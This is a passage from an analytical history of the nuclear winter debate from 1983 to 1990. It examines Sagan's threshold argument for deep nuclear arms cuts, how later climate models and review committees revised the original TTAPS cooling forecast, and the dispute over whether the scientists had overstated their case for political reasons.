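Sagan reached his largest audience on 20 November, when ABC showed *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, followed by a panel discussion on its programme *Viewpoint*. Knoblauch (2014), in *H-Diplo Article Review*, writes that Sagan warned tens of millions of Americans about nuclear winter in that one appearance. He also prepared presentations for a tour of college campuses. It is less clear how much this changed people's minds. Powell, in a master's thesis on the period, uses surveys to show that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film and the theory appeared. But the surveys are only indirect evidence that the campaign failed to move people, because they measured how likely people thought a war was, while Sagan's message was about how bad it would be.

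*Science* published the two papers on 23 December. Waiting for them would have delayed the launch by eight weeks, and critics and reporters would have seen the printed caveats at the same time as the headline. Sagan (1983) had himself set the standard for judging the decision not to wait when he opened his *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, by stating that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence than do assertions on other matters".

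### The argument for going below the threshold

The essay was far more careful than the article in *Parade*. Sagan told its readers, who were officials, scholars and strategists, that the model was one-dimensional and that winds might reduce the cooling in the Northern Hemisphere by about 30 per cent, from 40 °C to perhaps 30 °C. He then left this correction out of the rest of the essay "to provide a small margin of safety". He also left out an opposing effect, which was that sun-warmed smoke would make the air more stable and might stay up longer than the group had assumed. Policymakers therefore got the main caveats, but Sagan did not use them in the policy argument that followed.

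The argument itself has four premises:

1. A nuclear war could cause a climatic catastrophe that might end the human species, and extinction would be vastly worse than any lesser loss.
2. The catastrophe has a rough threshold, somewhere around 500 to 2,000 warheads. Smaller arsenals could not trigger it.
3. While arsenals are above the threshold, safety depends on every future leader, chain of command and computer, and nobody can guarantee that none of them will fail.
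4. Arsenals below the threshold would still be large enough for deterrence.

Sagan concluded that the nuclear powers had to bring the world total below the threshold, a reduction he put at more than 90 per cent.

Sagan supported the first premise with a calculation. If the human population stays constant and people live about 100 years, then some 500 trillion people will be born over the next ten million years, a typical lifetime for a successful species. (This implies a population of 5 billion, replaced 100,000 times.) A war that killed 500 million people would take a millionth as many lives as extinction. By this measure, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 500 million people. The argument holds for almost any probability of extinction above zero, which makes it very robust, perhaps too robust. He did not need to say how likely extinction was, and he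 had no estimate. A sceptic could fairly answer that the same arithmetic would let a remote chance of extinction from anything else override every ordinary concern, including the risk that disarmament might lead to war.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and the figures given for the threshold vary. Sagan put it in one place at a few hundred explosions over cities, or 2,000 to 3,000 high-yield explosions at ground level. Elsewhere he put it at 500 to 2,000 warheads of the types then deployed, and Time had reported 1,000. He wrote that prudent policy would assume a value below the bottom of the range. The essay counts about 18,000 strategic warheads in the American and Soviet arsenals, so a 90 per cent cut would leave 1,800, which is near the top of the range. Getting below 500 would require a cut of more than 97 per cent, shared among five nuclear powers. The proposed 90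 per cent cut was therefore smaller than his own reasoning required.

### What the threshold contributes

The chance of a climatic catastrophe in a given year is the chance of a nuclear war multiplied by the chance that such a war triggers the catastrophe. Cutting arsenals should make a war less likely to trigger it, but supporters of large arsenals believed that deep cuts would weaken deterrence and so make war more likely.

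Suppose, using invented figures, that large arsenals carry a 1 per cent yearly chance of war and that half of such wars would cause a nuclear winter. The yearly risk of nuclear winter is then 0.5 per cent. If deep cuts reduce the share from a half to a fifth, the risk falls to 0.2 per cent. But if weaker deterrence also raises the chance of war to 3 per cent, the risk becomes 0.6 per cent, slightly higher than it was before the cuts.

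If there is a true threshold, a war fought with arsenals below it has no chance of causing nuclear winter, so the yearly risk of nuclear winter is zero however likely war becomes. Sagan could therefore promise that at such levels "at least the worst could not happen". The threshold let him avoid the oldest dispute in nuclear strategy, and Martin is right to call the idea convenient for policy purposes.

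Part of the argument survives without a sharp threshold. If the danger grows steadily with the number of warheads, then fewer are safer, other things being equal, and 18,000 is very hard to defend. But a gradual increase in danger does not show how far to cut or guarantee safety at any particular level, and it reopens the dispute about deterrence. Sagan's own figures point to a gradual increase. He put the climatic threshold at about 100 Tg of smoke, injected more or less at once. By the simple calculation used earlier for an even layer of soot, 100 Tg would let through about 14 per cent of overhead sunlight and 50 Tg about 38 per cent, so half the threshold amount could still ruin a harvest. He granted that nations and global civilization would remain vulnerable below the threshold, an important concession because mass famine was the best-supported part of the biologists' case.

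A more serious problem is that deep cuts could raise the climatic damage per warhead by changing what countries target. A country with thousands of accurate warheads can plan to attack silos, but if it has only a few hundred, it cannot destroy an opponent's forces and will probably deter by threatening cities, which make the most soot. In the TTAPS city attack, 1,000 small warheads were enough to cause a freeze. The essay describes the targets as the centres of 100 major cities in NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which works out to about ten warheads per city. The total of 1,000 is in the middle of Sagan's range for the threshold.

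Sagan saw at least some of this. He noted that his range might be too high for explosions over cities, and he wanted limits on yields as arsenals shrank, so that fewer cities would burn. The advice to aim below 500 warheads is the best answer his argument allows. But it means that no warhead count is safe by itself, because the same few hundred weapons might do little to the climate if they fell on remote silos and a great deal if they fell on city centres.

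### The first strike that punishes the attacker

The essay's second argument concerns deliberate attack. The United States had about 1,050 land-based strategic missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400, and each side also had bomber bases, command posts and submarine ports. At two or three warheads per target, a convincing first strike would need between 2,200 and 4,500 warheads. Sagan thought this was near the climatic threshold and perhaps well over it. The attacker's victory might then last ten days, until the winds carried the smoke and dust to its own territory. In a lecture at Harvard's Kennedy School, quoted in Weiner's Harvard Crimson article *Really Cold War*, he said "the attacked nation need not lift a finger" for retribution to follow.

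This argument holds if an attack of a few thousand warheads would do the attacker unacceptable harm, whether or not there is a sharp threshold. A sharp and well-known threshold would weaken the argument, because a planner could design an attack that stayed just below it. Sagan replied that nobody could disarm a superpower with so few weapons, and that the victim would still have most of its forces and every reason to use them. But this reply relies on retaliation, which the argument was supposed to do without.

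The evidence for self-destruction was also weaker than the phrase suggests. In the TTAPS case of a 3,000-megaton attack on weapons only, with no fires, the land cooled by 5 to 10 °C. Sagan called the assumption of no fires highly conservative, since many targets lie near forests or towns, and he thought a 3,000-megaton war would probably wipe out American grain production. That would be a grave national disaster, but whether it amounts to suicide depends on the season, the size of the grain reserves and how much else burns. The evidence supported little more than the claim in the essay's summary that a major first strike "may be" an act of national suicide.

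Deterrence of this kind also works only on leaders who believe in it. Sagan pointed out that the strategist Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine, a hypothetical device that would destroy everyone if war broke out, is useless if the adversary does not know it exists. He wrote that a first strike would become less probable as leaders understood nuclear winter better. On this reasoning, the publicity and the link to Moscow would themselves help prevent a first strike. The same reasoning gave him a motive to state the danger with more confidence than a one-dimensional model could support, since leaders who doubted the result might not be deterred.

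The two arguments also conflict. If large arsenals make a first strike suicidal, they discourage one, and cutting them below the threshold removes that deterrent. Sagan admitted that early in the reductions almost all silos would become vulnerable to an attack too small to trigger the catastrophe. He proposed that both sides keep a retaliatory force that no attack could destroy, and reduce that force last. The arguments can be reconciled, because fear of climatic ruin restrains a calculating leader but doesn't prevent a launch caused by a computer fault or a madman. But someone who mainly fears a calculated attack has less reason to want the cuts than someone who mainly fears accidents.

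### Other ways to avoid a nuclear winter

Many strategists accepted the physics, at least for the sake of argument, but concluded that if burning cities cause the cold, the obvious remedy is to stop aiming at cities. A leading American strategist, whom Sagan did not name, had proposed treaties that would ban attacks on cities and limit warheads to 300 or 400 kilotons. Sagan answered that smaller warheads would help the ozone layer but do nothing to prevent the cold, and that no inspector could verify a promise about targets, because a crew could change the coordinates within an hour. The verification problem would make such a treaty hard to trust, but it does not show that changing targets would fail to help, and either side could do that without a treaty. Sagan's better objection was that many military and industrial targets lie in or beside cities, so a policy of sparing cities could still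 burn many of them.

New weapons offered another alternative to deep cuts. A one-kiloton warhead that burrowed two or three metres into the ground before exploding would dig a crater roughly 60 metres across. If accurate enough, it could destroy a hardened silo while starting very few fires. Sagan agreed that several thousand such explosions might not trigger a nuclear winter, but he worried that this would make the warheads ideal for a first strike by anyone who had taken TTAPS seriously. The changeover would also take years, during which both sides would have enough new weapons to frighten each other while still holding enough old ones to cause a nuclear winter. This is one of his stronger replies because it identifies how reducing the climate risk of nuclear war could make war more likely.

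He also expected supporters of missile defence to claim the finding for SDI. Optimistic estimates had 5 to 30 per cent of attacking missiles getting through such a shield. If 10,000 warheads were launched, 5 per cent would be 500, the bottom of his range, and an opponent could build more missiles to compensate. Defences that intercepted warheads at low altitude might also start fires themselves. Reason argued instead that an imperfect shield could still drastically reduce both the deaths and the effects on the climate. Both claims can be true, because a shield that stops most warheads would greatly reduce the smoke from a given attack but might not keep it below a low threshold.

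Weiner used the threshold to argue, as Sagan had not intended, that NATO could threaten to use small nuclear weapons on the battlefield against a Soviet invasion. If neither side would dare approach the threshold, he reasoned, the risk of escalation "virtually disappears". Sagan held that almost no nuclear war would stay small, given broken communications, panic and decisions that leaders would have to make in minutes. Weiner's plan would also require commanders to track during a war how close both sides had come to a threshold that Sagan could place only within a factor of four. Sagan also saw that the threshold might tempt smaller nuclear states to build 500 to 2,000 warheads so that the great powers would take them seriously.

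Rueter and Kalil (1991), in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, judge that hawks and doves both responded ideologically. Hawks used the finding to argue for limited nuclear options, modern weapons and missile defence, while doves used it to argue for arms control, disarmament or simple mutual deterrence. This describes the outcome fairly, but the finding was also compatible with all these positions. It showed that burning many cities would be disastrous for everyone, which policymakers could try to avoid in more than one way.

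### What it meant for the freeze

The moderates welcomed the extreme claim at first. Randall Kehler, who coordinated the freeze campaign, told Time that nobody could write the study off as "the rhetoric of antinuke activists". Sagan treated the freeze as a possible first step, and in his essay he compared it with two other proposals. Under the build-down, each side would retire more warheads than it added, and he calculated that the superpowers would not fall back below the threshold until about 2020. His preferred course, deep cuts, began with halving the arsenals and could bring them below the threshold by 2000, which made a freeze at existing levels look modest.

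But the climate argument also gave opponents of the freeze a new objection. Before 1983, they had mainly said that it would lock in a Soviet advantage. The magazine Reason called a freeze the worst possible response to nuclear winter, because it would preserve the older Soviet weapons, which the magazine considered the most dangerous to the atmosphere, and block their replacement with weapons that would cause less burning.

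## How other scientists revised the forecast, 1983 to 1990

In 1984, nearly everyone who argued about the nuclear freeze, missile defence or deep cuts in arsenals relied on temperatures from a model that did not simulate weather. TTAPS had asked other scientists to check the work, and over the next six years many did. They changed almost every number in the calculation, one by a factor of five. Some changes made the forecast more severe and others less, so the later forecasts were milder than the one from 1983 but still far from harmless.

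### Three calculations that agreed

Other scientists began checking the TTAPS forecast before the paper appeared. In August 1983, at a meeting in Erice in Sicily, MacCracken of Livermore and Vladimir Aleksandrov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences each presented a calculation. Because MacCracken worked at a weapons laboratory, critics could not easily accuse him of working for the peace movement. His model had two dimensions, height and latitude, and averaged conditions around each circle of latitude. *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict* (Muench, Banta and colleagues, 1988), which reviewed this early work for the US Air Force, lists his cooling over the continents as 30 to 60 °C, against 30 to 40 °C for TTAPS. These figures did not support Teller's associates at Livermore, who thought the TTAPS projections too severe.

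MacCracken expected a summer war to bring dark, nearly wintry conditions to the middle latitudes, and a winter war to make the winter somewhat harsher. He also tested a case in which the disturbed atmosphere produced less rain, so the smoke washed out more slowly. The lowest temperature was only slightly lower, but temperatures took about twice as long to reach it and to recover halfway to normal.

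Aleksandrov and his colleague Georgiy Stenchikov were the first to study nuclear winter with a general circulation model, according to *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023), an opinion article by scientists who took part in the research. Such a model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. The Moscow model was very coarse, with only two layers and boxes covering 12 degrees of latitude by 15 of longitude, roughly 1,300 by 1,200 kilometres in central Europe. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov ran it once, for 400 simulated days, with 150 Tg of smoke. The continents cooled by 20 to 40 °C and froze, even though the model, unlike the TTAPS model, let heat from the upper ocean warm the land.

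Three teams had reached similar answers with three kinds of model, but Muench and colleagues concluded that this was mostly not independent confirmation. The teams were in contact, and they used the same or similar estimates of how much soot the fires would make and how much light it would absorb. They also all skipped the first days of the fires and began with smoke that had already spread out. In each model, the optical depth was then above 3 for up to two weeks, which leaves almost no sunlight at the ground. At a seminar on Aleksandrov's work, the meteorologist Richard Lindzen pointed out that an optical depth of 30 would have cooled the ground no more than one of 3. The agreement was good evidence that a continent without sunlight gets very cold, but hardly any evidence of how much smoke a war would produce.

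### Winds, seasons and rain

Curt Covey, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson worked at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado, which had a much more detailed global climate model. In their first experiment, published in *Nature* in March 1984, they placed a uniform band of smoke around the globe between 30 and 60 degrees north and kept it there regardless of the winds. They gave the smoke an absorption optical depth of 3, a measure that counts only the light smoke absorbs and not the light it scatters, much of which still reaches the ground.

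After 10 to 15 days, the land in that band was on average 25 °C cooler than normal in July, 18 °C cooler in April and 4 °C cooler in January. The cooling was therefore about six times as great in July as in January, a difference TTAPS could not capture because it used the year's average sunlight. In the July run, most of North America and Asia north of 30 degrees froze by the tenth day. Western Europe and the western United States cooled much less because mild air from the sea travelled well inland above the cold surface layer and mixed downwards. The model may have exaggerated this effect, however. When another team ran a different model under the same conditions, the surface cooled by about 7 °C more, probably because the NCAR model carried heat down to the ground too readily.

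In a 1985 paper, Thompson then modelled smoke that could move. He released 180 Tg over the industrial areas of NATO and the Warsaw Pact during two days, at heights up to 7 kilometres. Within ten days some of it had reached almost everywhere north of 10 degrees. The sun heated the smoke, which rose past 20 kilometres and drifted as far as 30 degrees south. Although the smoke spread and thinned, the July cooling was 23 °C, almost the same as with the fixed band. With a third as much smoke the cooling was 14 °C, and with three times as much it was 26 °C. The model still left out the removal of smoke by rain, which was a serious omission.

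Robert Malone and colleagues at Los Alamos, the other main American weapons laboratory, filled that gap. They rebuilt the NCAR model with 20 layers instead of 9 and let the model's rain wash out the smoke. In a July simulation, they put 170 Tg of smoke into the lowest 9 kilometres of the atmosphere. Rain removed 40 per cent of it in the first six days, but then removal almost stopped. On day 40, about 61 Tg, or 36 per cent of the original amount, remained, and the atmosphere was losing only about half a per cent of its smoke per day.

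Air normally gets colder with height up to the tropopause, the boundary between the troposphere and the stratosphere, and warm air from below can rise through it and form rain clouds. In the Los Alamos run, sun-warmed smoke heated the air at about 15 kilometres by 60 °C near the equator and by some 100 °C in the Arctic. This put warm air above cold air, which stopped air from rising and forming clouds. The tropopause in effect moved down by 5 to 7 kilometres, leaving most of the remaining smoke above it, where rain could not remove it. When the team ran the model with particles that absorbed no sunlight, rain removed nearly all of them. The comparison shows that the smoke stayed aloft because it absorbed sunlight, as TTAPS had suggested from general reasoning and from dust storms on Mars.

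This process needs strong sun and plenty of smoke. In the January simulation, 14 per cent of the 170 Tg was left on day 40. In the July simulation with just 5 Tg, rain removed all but 7 per cent. On these figures, the smoke from a small war would mostly wash out within weeks, though models since 2007 have produced different results. The Los Alamos team could not follow the smoke above 32 kilometres, where their model's atmosphere ended, or beyond 40 days, the longest they could run it.

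The average July cooling over land between 30 and 60 degrees north was 20 °C, a little over half of the 36 °C in the TTAPS column. Rain and ocean heat had reduced the cooling, while solar heating had made the smoke last far longer than ordinary rain would allow.

### Corrections in both directions

One smaller correction also made the forecast milder, but another roughly cancelled it out. The NCAR and Los Alamos runs had ignored the infrared radiation that warm smoke sends down to the ground. When V. Ramaswamy and Jeffrey Kiehl included it in a one-dimensional model, the surface was about 7 °C less cold. Those runs had also ignored dust, and in the same model a layer of dust above the smoke increased the cooling from 32 to 40 °C.

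Patchy smoke lets more light through, and it may also produce its own rain. Brian Golding and colleagues at the British Meteorological Office tested this with a weather-forecasting model whose grid points were only 15 kilometres apart. They simulated the release of a column of smoke 150 kilometres wide on a fine June day. By the end of the 12-hour run, air was rising in and around the smoke, and a cloud had formed that did not appear in the run without smoke. The cloud held enough water to rain, but the rain would have evaporated in the dry air below. The model did not include any effect of the water on the smoke. Still, the result suggests that global models remove too little smoke in the first days, because they spread it over boxes hundreds of kilometres wide before such local weather can develop.

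Scientists disagreed most about how high the fires would lift the smoke and how much of it rain would remove as it rose. William Cotton at Colorado State University simulated an intense city fire in the unstable air of a June day in Denver. In his simulation, the plume carried 44 per cent of the smoke above the tropopause, and rain removed a few per cent at most. Robert Banta, one of the Air Force reviewers, used a version of the same model with more typical atmospheric conditions and found that 20 per cent reached the stratosphere. In completely dry air, nearly all the smoke stayed low, because most of the energy that lifts it comes from water vapour condensing in the cloud above the fire. When a team at Livermore reduced the heat of the fire to about 15 per cent of a firestorm's, almost all the smoke stayed below 4 kilometres.

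Muench and colleagues thought weaker fires of this kind were more likely in a modern city because of its streets and other firebreaks. They therefore expected most of the smoke to start low, where ordinary weather systems could reach it, and assumed that half of it would be gone before the plumes merged. The TTAPS group came to believe that rain would promptly remove only 10 to 25 per cent, and nobody could settle the disagreement by experiment without burning a city.

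Alan Robock, by contrast, found in 1984 that snow and ice would make the cold outlast the smoke. In his simple model of the Earth's heat balance, snow built up on cold ground and ice on cold seas, and both reflected sunlight that would have warmed the surface. In a one-dimensional model published the same year by Crutzen and two colleagues, the land cooled by about 40 °C and recovered nine tenths of the loss in about 45 days. When they let sooty snow cover the frozen ground, the recovery took about 90 days.

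Forest fires in 1987 provided a partial check on the forecast. In September, dense smoke filled the valley of the Klamath River in northern California for three weeks, and daytime temperatures fell as much as 20 °C below normal. Smoke from huge fires in China in May 1987 cooled Alaska by 2 to 6 °C in the daytime. Turco and colleagues considered this consistent with theory and noted that city smoke would be much blacker. But nights in these places were no colder than usual, and a valley surrounded by clear sky can draw warmth from outside, unlike a darkened hemisphere.

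### "Nuclear winter reappraised"

In 1986 two members of the NCAR team presented the revised forecast to a wider public in *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986). It appeared in *Foreign Affairs*, where Sagan had argued for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals less than three years earlier. Thompson and Schneider withdrew the forecast of a global apocalypse, which they now considered extremely improbable. AIP summarises their conclusion as a "ruinous" nuclear fall (autumn) in place of an apocalyptic winter, and "nuclear autumn" soon became the usual label.

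The article carried weight because of who wrote it. Schneider and Thompson had helped build the case for severe cooling, and in their own 1984 simulation most of two continents froze in July. They were not weapons scientists or supporters of the Reagan administration, and nobody could say they did not understand the models.

The scientists who revised the forecast still warned of a danger to food, and comparing the cooling to autumn can hide how serious that danger was. In Thompson's 1985 run with 60 Tg of smoke, the land between 30 and 60 degrees north cooled by 14 °C in July. If a normal July average there is 25 °C, that leaves 11 °C, a typical October temperature. Such cold does little harm in October, because farmers have already brought in the harvest, but in July it kills or stunts crops that are still growing, and occasional frosts would kill much of what survived.

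Turco and colleagues later pointed out that the NCAR smoke profile in the *Foreign Affairs* article was the lowest that climate modellers were using, which favoured the milder result. Half of the smoke started below 2.8 kilometres, whereas newer simulations of city fires put that midpoint at 4 to 6 kilometres. In July simulations, 25 to 40 per cent of the smoke escaped the rain when it started at NCAR's heights, and up to 60 per cent when it started higher. The Air Force reviewers, however, had their own reasons for expecting low smoke, and nobody had managed to narrow the range of estimates.

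Russell Seitz and others who had never believed in nuclear winter cited Thompson and Schneider's article as proof that the theory had collapsed. Thompson and Schneider disagreed with that reading and kept studying the subject. In 1988 they published simulations that included an ocean. Robock and colleagues report that these simulations confirmed the finding that snow and sea ice prolong the cold.

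### What the committees concluded

Two large committees reviewed the same evidence more slowly. The National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, appointed 18 scientists under George Carrier of Harvard, and 29 others contributed. Their report, published in December 1984, was mainly a review of the evidence and how much of it was uncertain. The committee's central estimate of smoke was 180 Tg, which Thompson then used, and it assumed that rain would immediately remove half of the smoke. It considered severe cooling a clear possibility but thought the uncertainties were too large for a firm forecast.

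SCOPE, the international committee, published two volumes in January 1986, one on the atmosphere and one on ecology and farming, and later updated them. In 1988 it gave climate modellers three standard cases, with absorption optical depths of 0.3, 1 and 3. It attached no probabilities to them, so a reader could treat all three as equally likely. Using standard cases was a sensible way to handle the disagreement about fires, because the models could calculate the cooling from a given amount of smoke but not how much smoke there would be.

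In the latest three-dimensional models, July smoke cooled the land between 30 and 70 degrees north by about 5, 13 and 22 °C in the three cases. From a normal summer average of 25 °C, that leaves 20, 12 and 3 °C, so the average stayed above freezing even in the worst case. But in the two smokier cases, temperatures in the interiors of continents fell by 30 to 35 °C or more for a day at a time, which is enough to freeze the ground in midsummer. Someone describing the same simulation could therefore accurately say that the land would stay above freezing or that it would freeze in July, depending on whether they meant the average or the coldest places.

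### The TTAPS group's own revision

In January 1990 the five original scientists published a reappraisal in *Science*. Most of it concerns smoke. Turco and colleagues listed what would burn, estimated how much soot each material gives off, and added up the results:

| Material | Burned (Tg) | Soot released (Tg) |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and lumber | 4,000 | 40 |
| Oil and fuel | 600 | 36 |
| Plastics | 200 | 16 |
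| Asphalt roofing | 125 | 12.5 |
| Vegetation | 150 | 0.5 |
| Total | 5,075 | 105 |

They assumed that rain would promptly remove 20 per cent of the soot, leaving 84 Tg, or 0.33 grams above each square metre of the Northern Hemisphere. At 7 square metres of absorption per gram, the absorption optical depth is 2.3. The 1983 figure was lower, about 1.4, because only 10 to 20 per cent of the 225 Tg of smoke in the old baseline was soot, and the rest absorbed little light.

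The new estimate was thus somewhat darker than the old one, but it was based on different inputs. The group said that in 1983 it had overestimated the material that would burn by a factor of two to three, underestimated the soot from each tonne of fuel by a factor of about five, and overestimated the share that rain would remove by a factor of about two. These errors largely cancelled out, and the group concluded that the predicted effects had changed by no more than a factor of two.

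This is more reassuring about the result than about the method. The 1983 calculation came close to the 1990 one partly by luck, because its errors offset one another. Had they all been in the same direction, it would have been wrong by a factor of ten or more. The new central figure was also still uncertain. When the group took the low and high ends of every range, the soot ran from 20 to 290 Tg and the optical depth from 0.24 to 10.4. The lowest optical depth would cut sunlight by about 35 per cent, and the highest would block practically all of it. Muench and colleagues had made a similar calculation for the Air Force, with the smoke covering half the hemisphere, and got optical depths from 0.2 to 10, so scientists on both sides of the political argument were about equally uncertain.

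Oil, plastics and asphalt make up less than a fifth of the fuel in the table but give off about three fifths of the soot. As few as 200 sites held two thirds of the world's refining capacity. Sagan and his colleagues calculated that an attack on refineries with a few hundred small weapons, totalling a few megatons at most, could produce an absorption optical depth of about 1, which is SCOPE's middle case. Sagan had put the threshold at 500 to 2,000 warheads, but such an attack might darken the hemisphere with fewer than 500. The group did not suggest that anyone planned this, but the calculation weakened the idea that some number of warheads was safe.

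Turco and colleagues now projected that a summer war would cool the northern middle latitudes by 10 to 20 °C on average, and by as much as 35 °C in places. The following table lists this projection with the earlier estimates. The rows are not strictly comparable because the teams averaged over different areas and periods.

| Study | Model | Smoke | Cooling over land |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 | One column of air | 225 Tg | About 36 °C without ocean heat; average of 10 to 25 °C with it |
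| MacCracken, 1983 | Height and latitude | Similar to TTAPS | 30 to 60 °C |
| Aleksandrov and Stenchikov, 1983 | Three-dimensional, two layers | 150 Tg | 20 to 40 °C |
| Covey, Schneider and Thompson, 1984 | Three-dimensional, smoke fixed in place | Absorption optical depth 3 | July 25 °C, April 18 °C, January 4 °C |
| Crutzen and colleagues, 1984 | One column of air | 140 Tg | About 40 °C |
| Thompson, 1985 | Three-dimensional, smoke moves, no rain-out | 60, 180 or 540 Tg | July 14, 23 or 26 °C |
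| Malone and colleagues, 1985 to 1986 | Three-dimensional, smoke moves and rains out | 60, 170 or 500 Tg | July 10, 20 or 30 °C |
| SCOPE's standard cases, 1988 | Several three-dimensional models | Absorption optical depth 0.3, 1 or 3 | July 5, 13 or 22 °C |
| Turco and colleagues, 1990 | Review of the above | 105 Tg of soot | Summer average of 10 to 20 °C, up to 35 °C in places |

Newspapers and magazines described these revisions as a retreat. In May 1989 *The Scientist* reported in a front-page article, "'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold", that the theory was making a comeback in a version "far from being a Halloween horror story". Eleven days after the reappraisal appeared in *Science*, the *New York Times* covered it under the headline "Nuclear Winter Theorists Pull Back".

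The reporters were right that the public claim had shrunk, though most of the group's 1983 paper had held up, as the scientists said. The group compared its new estimate of average cooling, 10 to 20 °C, with its old one of 10 to 25 °C and saw only a small change. But the old average had been a detail of the 1983 paper, and the figure Sagan took to the public was minus 25 °C. Nothing in the 1990 article supports that figure for the land as a whole. The group described its first forecast as "extensive regions of prolonged freezing", but the 1990 article predicted freezing summer temperatures only "in some regions".

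### Extinction, deep freeze and starvation

People in 1983 had heard three predictions bundled together, and the research of the next seven years affected them very differently.

Of the claims made in 1983, the possibility of human extinction held up worst. No modeller ever produced a result that implied it, and the results for the Southern Hemisphere were evidence against it. Barrie Pittock and colleagues calculated that Australia would cool by 2 to 4 °C and get about half its usual rain, which would badly hurt farming but leave the continent habitable. Turco and colleagues wrote in 1990 that the effects of a nuclear war could threaten most of the human population, a grave claim but a weaker one than extinction. The idea faded without a formal retraction because the biologists of 1983 had given no estimate that others could refute.

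Later studies still predicted freezing, but less of it than TTAPS had. In most of the baseline simulations that Turco and colleagues reviewed, some land froze even in midsummer, but the models differed considerably in the extent and duration of the freezing. A war in winter would have lowered temperatures only a few degrees below normal. The continent-wide, months-long freeze that TTAPS had presented as the baseline was now a worst case that required heavy smoke, slow removal of that smoke and a war in a bad season.

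The case that nuclear war would cause mass starvation became stronger, because scientists found new ways for crops to fail. In the July simulations, rainfall over land between 30 and 70 degrees north fell by about 75 per cent, and it fell by nearly as much in SCOPE's mildest case as in its worst. In most of the models, the Asian summer monsoon also failed, in countries that might have had no part in the war. Concern about the ozone layer returned too, for a new reason. Early three-dimensional calculations suggested that hot smoke would push the northern ozone layer southward and speed up the destruction of what remained, so that 40 to 50 per cent would be gone within 20 days. These results, which two teams presented at meetings in 1988, were preliminary and deserve less weight than the rainfall figures.

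A US government science panel reviewed SCOPE's work on farming that year and judged that the work had probably underestimated the damage. The Air Force reviewers, who did not want deep arms cuts, reached much the same conclusion. Muench and colleagues reported that a given amount of soot would cool the surface less than the early studies had claimed, but they were more certain than before that survivors far from the fighting would suffer for a long time.

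Nuclear war could cause famine without freezing the continents. But because the theory was called "nuclear winter," anyone who showed that July temperatures would stay above freezing could claim to have ruled out famine too.

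## The charge of political advocacy, 1984 to 1988

While modellers were revising the temperature estimates, critics were also arguing about the scientists who had published them. Some thought the calculation was wrong, some thought Sagan and his colleagues had oversold it, and a few thought they had produced it for political reasons. Each accusation needed its own evidence, but critics often combined them, so a reader who accepted a criticism of the smoke estimates could easily conclude that the scientists had political motives.

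### Objections to the science

John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, published his first cautionary comment in January 1984, less than three weeks after the TTAPS paper appeared. In March he followed it with an editorial, "Nuclear winter not yet established", in the same issue as NCAR's first simulation. *Reason* quoted his advice that talk of some consequences of nuclear war "had better be postponed until the underlying assumptions are better understood". This was a fair criticism of how confidently the theory had been presented at its launch, but it is demanding as a general rule. Scientists still disagreed about the fires in 1990, so anyone who followed it would have said nothing about a possible famine for the rest of the decade.

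The atmospheric physicist S. Fred Singer published his criticisms in the *Wall Street Journal* in February 1984 and later in *Nature* and *Science*. Like most critics, he concentrated on the uncertainties in existing climate models and did not offer one himself.

Edward Teller, more specifically, doubted that smoke could stay in the troposphere for weeks or months. His reason was that the atmosphere holds roughly 10,000 times as much water as the 225 Tg of smoke in the TTAPS baseline, and evaporation and rain replace all of that water in about a week. The Los Alamos simulations later showed that he was right about ordinary smoke but had not accounted for how black smoke stops rain when the sun warms it.

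Howard Maccabee, the physician who wrote the article in Reason, compared the baseline war with the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which put about 200 million tonnes of particles into the stratosphere and cooled the Northern Hemisphere by only 0.4 to 0.7 °C. The masses are similar, but the comparison fails because volcanic particles mostly scatter sunlight and soot absorbs it. His criticism of the 100-megaton attack on cities was stronger. TTAPS had assumed twice as much combustible material for that case as for the baseline, and more smoke from burning it. The group could defend these assumptions, since city centres hold more fuel than suburbs, but they were part of the reason the predicted cooling was almost as great for a war with a fiftieth of the explosive power.

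Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at MIT, made both the technical and the political complaint in *Towards a scientific exercise* (Emanuel, 1986), which introduced the British study of a single smoke plume to readers of *Nature*. He wrote that scientists' sense of responsibility for the bomb had at times tainted their objectivity, and that nuclear winter research had "become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". He objected that researchers had not quantified the large uncertainties about fires and smoke, that their global models were highly approximate, and that their results had reached the popular press before peer review.

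The complaint about the press was true of TTAPS. The complaint about uncertainty fits Sagan's article in *Parade* but hardly fits the field in January 1986, since the National Research Council's report of December 1984 had been largely about uncertainty. Crude models are a reason to distrust a precise forecast, but not a sign of bad faith.

### Who the critics were

Several of the critics had disputed environmental alarms before. Martin notes that Maddox's 1972 book *The Doomsday Syndrome* attacked prophecies of environmental ruin, and that Singer's calculations had upset people who thought supersonic airliners might seriously damage the ozone layer. One of the British plume modellers had been on a team that played down the effects of Concorde. Teller believed that a country could prevent nuclear war by being able to fight one. Maccabee had been president of Doctors for Disaster Preparedness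 and wanted more spending on civil defence, which promoters of nuclear winter had declared pointless.

Martin finds the same continuity on the other side. Ehrlich had been warning of ecological collapse since *The Population Bomb*, and Sagan, to a lesser extent, had also stressed how easily people could disrupt the environment. In nearly every case, scientists kept the view of nature's fragility or resilience they had held in earlier disputes. Martin does not find this surprising or think it makes anyone wrong.

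Criticism from people who favoured arms control is more telling, because they had no political reason to want the theory to fail. George Rathjens of MIT chaired the Council for a Livable World, which lobbied for arms control. In *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, Seitz (1986) quotes him as calling the theory "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public in my memory". Some of Seitz's other quotations turned out to be unreliable, so this one needs some caution, but Rathjens had also published his own doubts in 1985.

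Jonathan Katz, a physicist at Washington University, was not neutral, but he had helped to prepare the National Research Council's report as a member of its panel. When Sagan presented the report as an endorsement of TTAPS, Katz wrote to the *New York Times* that it had emphasised "very large uncertainties". He added that the problem "does not need partisans claiming that it is settled". Ehrlich had gone further than Sagan, saying at the Washington conference that there was "simply no question" that the long-term effects of a nuclear war of any size would be catastrophic, and so no need to wait for more research. Neither of the papers in *Science* supports that statement.

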